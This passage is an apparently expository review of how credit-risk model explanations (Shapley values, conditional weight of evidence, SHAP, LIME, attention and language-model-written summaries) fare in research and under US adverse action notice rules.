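The main reason is late payments in one comparison and card credit in the other. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large. The random group is closer to the commentary's example, which doesn't require the people who passed to resemble the applicant. A comparison with similar people can also make a serious problem look minor because they all share it.

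The random group also gives an odd result, because the second reason would be the length of the applicant's credit history even though the oldest account is more than 24 years old. In the simulation's risk formula, a long history counts against anyone who uses more than about 18% of their card credit. The reason is therefore faithful to the model, but few applicants would find it plausible.

### Factors that act together

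Choosing a suitable reference doesn't settle how to divide joint effects among the factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
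|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the log-odds more than correcting either of those. If the credit bureau had reported the card use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. A notice with four reasons would list every factor in this example, but real models usually have more factors than a notice has room for.

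Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve the problem in this case but fail in another. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 4 if the applicant has either a short history or high card use, but no more for having both. For an applicant with both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets a score of 0. The lender would then leave the reasons for the largest penalty out of the notice, even though lenders may not omit a principal reason under the commentary. Baseline Shapley values again give each factor a score of 2.

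Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to explain why a factor's share of the gap should decide which reasons the applicant sees. They don't propose a rule to replace the ranking. The commentary doesn't settle whether that share should decide, because it requires lenders to give the principal reasons but doesn't define how to treat joint effects.

A lender could treat credit history and card use as one factor, which would get the full 4 in both cases and rank first. The applicant still wouldn't know whether correcting only one of them would be enough.

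Shanklin and colleagues also proved that the Wells Fargo procedure always selects the notice that scores highest on a weighted version of faithfulness correlation. A lender therefore can't use a high score on that measure as independent evidence that the procedure picks the right reasons.

### Conditional weight of evidence

On a scorecard, card use of 85% has the same weight of evidence for a person with a spotless 15-year record as for someone with a two-year record and recent late payments. In October 2026 Sudjianto and Burakov proposed a version for boosted trees that depends on the rest of the applicant's record:

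conditional weight of evidence = logit(risk given the full record) − logit(risk given the record without this factor)

Suppose people who match an applicant on everything except card credit have an average default risk of 10%, and the applicant's card information raises this to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the card information has a conditional weight of evidence of ln(2.25) = 0.81. A negative value would mean the card information lowered the risk.

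The most accurate way to estimate the risk without a factor in their simulation was to train a second model, without that factor, to predict the first model's probabilities. The typical error was between 0.09 and 0.18, depending on the factor, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 when they trained the second model on actual defaults. The approach worked well for card credit and late payments, whose true values varied widely between applicants. For instalment loans, the error was 0.09, hardly better than the 0.10 they would have got by assuming the loans never mattered.

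They then used 9,443 real FICO records of home-equity credit lines, with 21 features in six groups. They set a cutoff that approved half the applicants and compared each denied applicant with 30 who had narrowly passed. The table gives averages for the denied applicants.

| Factor | Conditional weight of evidence | Contribution to the score gap | Main reason for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.30 | 0.37 | 39% |
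| Card and other revolving credit | 0.33 | 0.36 | 32% |
| Length of credit history | 0.14 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Inquiries | 0.13 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Number and mix of accounts | 0.04 | 0.11 | 4% |
| Instalment loans | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0% |

The two measures give similar averages for late payments and revolving credit, but they may still differ for individual applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov couldn't check the accuracy of the estimates here, because nobody knows the true values for real people. The two ways of training the second model gave closely related results for revolving credit (a correlation of 0.87) but not for instalment loans (0.35). The denials are also hypothetical, because the researchers chose the cutoff themselves.

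Sudjianto and Burakov state that conditional weight of evidence is not a reason for a denial. It measures what a factor reveals about default, while a notice has to explain the lender's score. For example, if two columns record the same late payment, neither adds information once the lender knows the other, so both have a conditional weight of evidence of 0. The score may still depend heavily on either column, but a notice based on this measure would leave the late payment out.

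The measure also depends on whose records the lender has. Lenders usually see repayments only from people they approved, so the riskiest applicants are missing from the comparison. In the simulation, using only customers approved under an earlier policy raised the evidence from late payments by an average of 0.74 for denied applicants. An analyst can still use the measure to judge whether a factor adds anything to the rest of an applicant's file.

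### Reasons and advice

A reason is something that counted against the applicant, while counterfactual advice is a change that would have led to approval. Suppose the applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' first example is 3.5 above the lender's cutoff in log-odds. Reducing card use would lower the log-odds by 4, which is enough for approval, but correcting only the delinquency would lower them by 3, which is not enough. The best advice is therefore to reduce card use, which the two-reason notice doesn't mention. That advice can't replace the notice, though, because it leaves out delinquency, the factor with the largest share of the gap.

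Applicants can do little about some genuine reasons for a denial. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which lists short residence in the area, a recent change of job and overextended finances as examples of reasons that would help consumers. An applicant can pay off debt, but has to wait to build up a longer residence or employment. The largest factor for the Wells Fargo applicant with a 29.4% risk was credit history, which nobody can lengthen quickly. However, that applicant was only 0.22 above the cutoff, and inquiries had contributed 1.17, so waiting for recent inquiries to drop out of the record would probably have been enough to get below it.

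Nair and colleagues suggest that the lender account for this by searching for the nearest approved profile while changing only the features the applicant can realistically change. The answer then depends on which features the lender considers changeable and on how it compares, say, one fewer inquiry with a lower card balance.

Unlike giving a reason, giving advice also requires the lender to make a prediction about the applicant's next application. Paying off a card changes both the balance and the share of credit in use, so the lender has to work out the combined effect. Advice based on the nearest approved profile leaves no margin for error, so an applicant who makes exactly the recommended change could still fall just short of approval if the lender has since retrained its model.

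## How explanations of credit-risk models have fared in tests

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, ran what they believed was the only public, independent test of explanation tools built around US lending rules. Stanford researchers and the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab did the study together, using credit bureau records of people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. The team trained its own models rather than using lenders' models: two simple ones on 44 features (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two complex ones on 652 (XGBoost and a larger neural network).

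### Four reasons for each denial

The researchers treated applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% as rejected and sampled 3,000 of them. Five companies that sell explanation software named the four features most responsible for each denial, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools. Of these nine tools, four picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values, two picked those with the largest SHAP values regardless of sign, and three used LIME.

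Nobody knew the true reasons for the denials, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for a real applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named features, and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it would, something other than those four features must have contributed to the denial. In the second, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and counted how often the predicted risk fell to an approvable level. They repeated both tests with four random features for comparison.

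| Source of the four features | Complex models: similar applicant approved (low is good) | Complex models: approved after changes (high is good) | Logistic regression: similar applicant approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the tools that used positive SHAP values were far better than random, while LIME was only slightly better. Ignoring the sign made the SHAP tools much worse. With the two that ranked SHAP values by absolute size, the model would have approved about a fifth of the similar applicants. These tools can fill one of the four places with a feature that helped the applicant. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, which may explain part of their poor result. But even with the best LIME tool, the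 model would have approved 20% of similar applicants, compared with 6% with the worst tool that used positive SHAP values.

The search for similar applicants improves on most tests of sufficiency because it compares the applicant with a real person, not an artificial input. But people who match on one feature tend to match on related ones, so a tool could pass by listing annual income when the model uses only monthly income. The other test guards against this, since changing a feature that the model ignores has no effect. The positive SHAP tools also passed that test, and changing the features they listed always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the most closely correlated features did.

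Even with the best tool, the complex models approved only 15% of rejected applicants after the four features were changed. Many applicants were far above the cutoff, and a model with hundreds of features gives little weight to any four of them. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the named features were the most important, only that these features mattered more than the alternatives they tried.

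### Disagreement between tools

Two tools can both pass these tests and still give an applicant different reasons. Pairs of tools that used positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four features on the complex models and 2.4 on the logistic regression.

Blattner and colleagues report that most of the disagreement between good tools disappears after allowing for related features, but their figures support this only when the features are grouped very coarsely. When they sorted the features into 14 types, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, the average overlap rose from 1.8 to 2.3, which removes about a fifth of the disagreement. The overlap reached 3.1 when they used only four groups: mortgages, home-equity lines, credit cards and everything else. With so few groups, tools will often agree by chance, and an applicant would learn very little from a notice that gave "credit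 cards" as a reason.

The results are also anonymous, so a lender can't use them to choose a product and would have to run similar tests on its own model.

### Paths to approval

The companies also proposed changes that might get each applicant approved within a year. The researchers asked for about four changes, but some tools produced hundreds.

| Model | Average number of changes | Approved after the changes |
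|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost got 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. Between a quarter and two-fifths of all the proposed changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real records.

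The changes seldom matched the reasons given for the denial. For 37% of applicants to the XGBoost model, a company's proposed changes included none of the four features it had named as reasons. The invented examples in the previous section suggested that reasons and advice differ, and these results from real credit records support that.

More detailed reasons could help applicants or mislead them. FinRegLab's project summary, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), gives the example of a model that penalises late mortgage payments more heavily when the mortgage is large. If the notice mentioned both the late payments and the mortgage's size, the applicant might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

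The study's records end in 2017, and the companies have probably changed their tools since 2023. FinRegLab has continued to work on consumer lending, and its *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) covers machine learning and cash-flow data. Other researchers have since tested explanations on credit data by retraining the models, as described earlier.

### Attention and company reports

*Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (Tan and Kok, 2025) presents TinyXRA, a small transformer that reads US companies' annual reports and sorts the companies into three risk groups. It predicts several measures of risk based on share returns, such as volatility, rather than whether a company will default. Tan and Kok collect the words with high attention weights into a word cloud to give analysts an overview of the risks in a given year.

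Tan and Kok prefer attention to LIME and SHAP partly because the weights come directly from the model and need no approximation, which they say makes the explanations more accurate. The weights are exact, but that doesn't make them an accurate measure of influence, especially since TinyXRA's encoder, a version of BERT, mixes information between words. They also cite Wiegreffe and Pinter in support of attention as an explanation, although that paper didn't show that attention weights measure importance.

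Tan and Kok test their explanations by removing increasing shares of the most attended words and sentences and measuring the effect on the model's performance. This is much better than only displaying a word cloud, but a fall in performance supports attention as an explanation only as far as it exceeds the fall from removing the same amount of random text. Performance is also an average over many companies, so the test can't show whether the highlighted words determined a particular company's rating.

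The same paper also tested TF-IDF, a simpler method that scores words by how often they occur in a document and how rare they are in others, ignoring their order. In predicting volatility, TF-IDF was nearly as good as TinyXRA in most years and sometimes better. For 2022, its F1 score was 75.8% and TinyXRA's was 75.1%. This suggests that much of the evidence is in which words a report contains, and a long report probably contains many words that point to the same rating. If so, quite different word clouds could accompany the same prediction, as Jain and Wallace found with long film reviews.

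### A model that barely uses the interest rate

Developers of credit models chart importance rankings and also use them to make decisions. In the FinRegLab study, one company used SHAP importance to decide which features could only raise or only lower the predicted risk, and another built its model from the 20 most important features. A misleading ranking can therefore change the model itself.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026), Pratama and Tseng audited the explanations of a credit model they had built. They trained the model, which combines four boosted tree models and a neural network, on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They computed SHAP values for the whole combination, not for one component.

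The interest rate and a record of previous default had some of the largest positive coefficients in a logistic regression on the same data. In the combined model, the interest rate ranked only 12th of 17 features by average absolute SHAP value, and previous default ranked 16th. Pratama and Tseng attribute these low rankings to loan grade, an internal rating from A to G that ranked second. Grade is closely tied to the interest rate and to credit history, so the other two features add little to a model that uses it.

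This is plausible, but they didn't test it, which they could have done by, for example, removing loan grade and retraining the model. The two rankings also measure different things, so previous default could have a large coefficient but a low average SHAP value if few applicants have defaulted before.

Loan grade is the more serious problem for a denial notice. Pratama and Tseng warn that a notice based on this model would leave out previous defaults even when those defaults had lowered the applicant's grade. Such a notice could be faithful to the model without giving the reason for the decision. "Loan grade" would probably not be specific enough under Regulation B, because citing it comes close to saying that the applicant scored too low. A lender with such a model would also have to explain how it set the grade.

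Pratama and Tseng also compared SHAP with LIME. The two methods' top-ten lists shared eight features, but two random lists of ten from 17 features would share about six. The order differed more. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it 11th.

Pratama and Tseng overstate one of the audit's warnings, because a perfectly consistent model can produce the pattern they warn about. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, which they describe as close to a coin flip and a sign of instability. Suppose, however, that higher income always lowers the predicted risk, and the reference income is $50,000. Income then gets a positive SHAP value for someone who earns $30,000 and a negative one for someone who earns $70,000. If half the applicants earn less than the reference, the signs will be evenly split, even though each applicant's income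 determines their sign.

### Explanations written by language models

SHAP values are hard for most people to read, so some developers have a language model turn them into prose. Pratama and Tseng did this with Phi-2, a small model Microsoft released in 2023. They gave it the applicant's details and the four main features, with the direction of each feature's effect, and told it to explain the risk in two or three sentences.

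In one case checked in detail, an applicant who earned $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. Phi-2 explained the high risk by the applicant's age, income, home ownership and plan to start a venture. It was right only about home ownership, since the attributions showed that the other three had lowered the predicted risk. Age wasn't among the four features Phi-2 was supposed to explain. Phi-2 also omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect.

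The explanation reads well and would seem reasonable to many loan officers, because young borrowers and new ventures are often risky. But this is one case from a small, old model, and Pratama and Tseng make clear that it does not show how often such errors happen.

They propose three automatic checks: every feature in the text must be on the list given to the model, every direction must match, and the most important feature must appear. If a check fails, the lender can use a fixed template. These checks are easy to run and would have caught all the errors here. But they compare the text only with the attributions, so they can't detect mistakes in the attributions, which in this case were averages of scores from SHAP and LIME, two methods that ranked the features differently.

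Larger language models made almost no mistakes on an easier task. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the features of a loan application in order of importance and asked them to return the ranked list. The models made one error in 3,000 answers, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in the name of a feature. But the answers contained no sentences or directions of effect, so most of the errors that Phi-2 made were not possible in this task.

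The same models did badly when they had to work out the ranking themselves. They received an applicant's 24 features, the predicted risk and whether the loan was repaid, and had to name the four features that mattered most to the credit model. The table shows the average share of their picks that were among the credit model's top four features, ranked by SHAP value for an XGBoost model or by coefficient times feature value for a logistic regression. Random guessing would average 17%.

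| Language model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, with two examples | XGBoost | XGBoost, with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, three of the six results were worse than guessing. For the logistic regression, the reference ranking may partly explain the poor results. It multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, which in effect compares the applicant with someone whose features are all zero, and that person may be nothing like a real applicant. A language model could therefore score lower even if it named sensible reasons.

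All three language models are now old, but a newer one would face the same obstacle. An applicant's details and a single prediction don't reveal how the credit model weighs its features, so the language model has to guess from general knowledge about lending. It could do better if it could run the credit model on altered applications, as SHAP and LIME do. Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should present attributions computed by another method, not replace that method.

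### Evidence for different uses

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know which features drive its predictions overall and whether any of them disadvantage a protected group. Blattner and colleagues found that some tools could identify features behind much of the gap between racial groups. But removing a few of those features made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models found better compromises between accuracy and fairness, without first explaining the original model.

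The same study found that some tools could help monitor a model in use by identifying features that accounted for a significant part of the change in predictions and accuracy on data from a later period. The 2026 audit could not test this because its dataset has no dates. It found that altering the inputs by about 1% changed the predicted risk by an average of 7.8 percentage points, which a lender would want to know before relying on self-reported income.

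A credit analyst can tolerate a less accurate explanation than an applicant can, because the analyst has the whole file and can question a reason that looks wrong. But analysts may not question a false explanation if it is fluent. Neither language-model study measured whether analysts notice when an explanation reverses the direction of an effect.

The most relevant evidence for denial notices comes from the FinRegLab study's tests of the four named features. However, the researchers couldn't check how well the features translate into the reasons that applicants read, because the credit bureau required them to hide some feature names from the companies. FinRegLab notes that lenders usually group related features under broader reason codes. When a model has hundreds of features, this grouping can lose a lot of information and turn a faithful attribution into a vague or wrong reason.

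All the credit models in these studies were also built for research. According to FinRegLab, lenders were already using machine-learning models to decide hundreds of thousands of credit applications a week in 2023. Outsiders know little about how lenders check such models, even on matters that the law has covered for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe *The Fair Lending Model* as the first empirical account of how financial institutions test for algorithmic discrimination in practice. A comparable study of denial notices would need a lender's actual model, the group the lender compares applicants with, its rules for turning features into reason codes, and the notices it sent.
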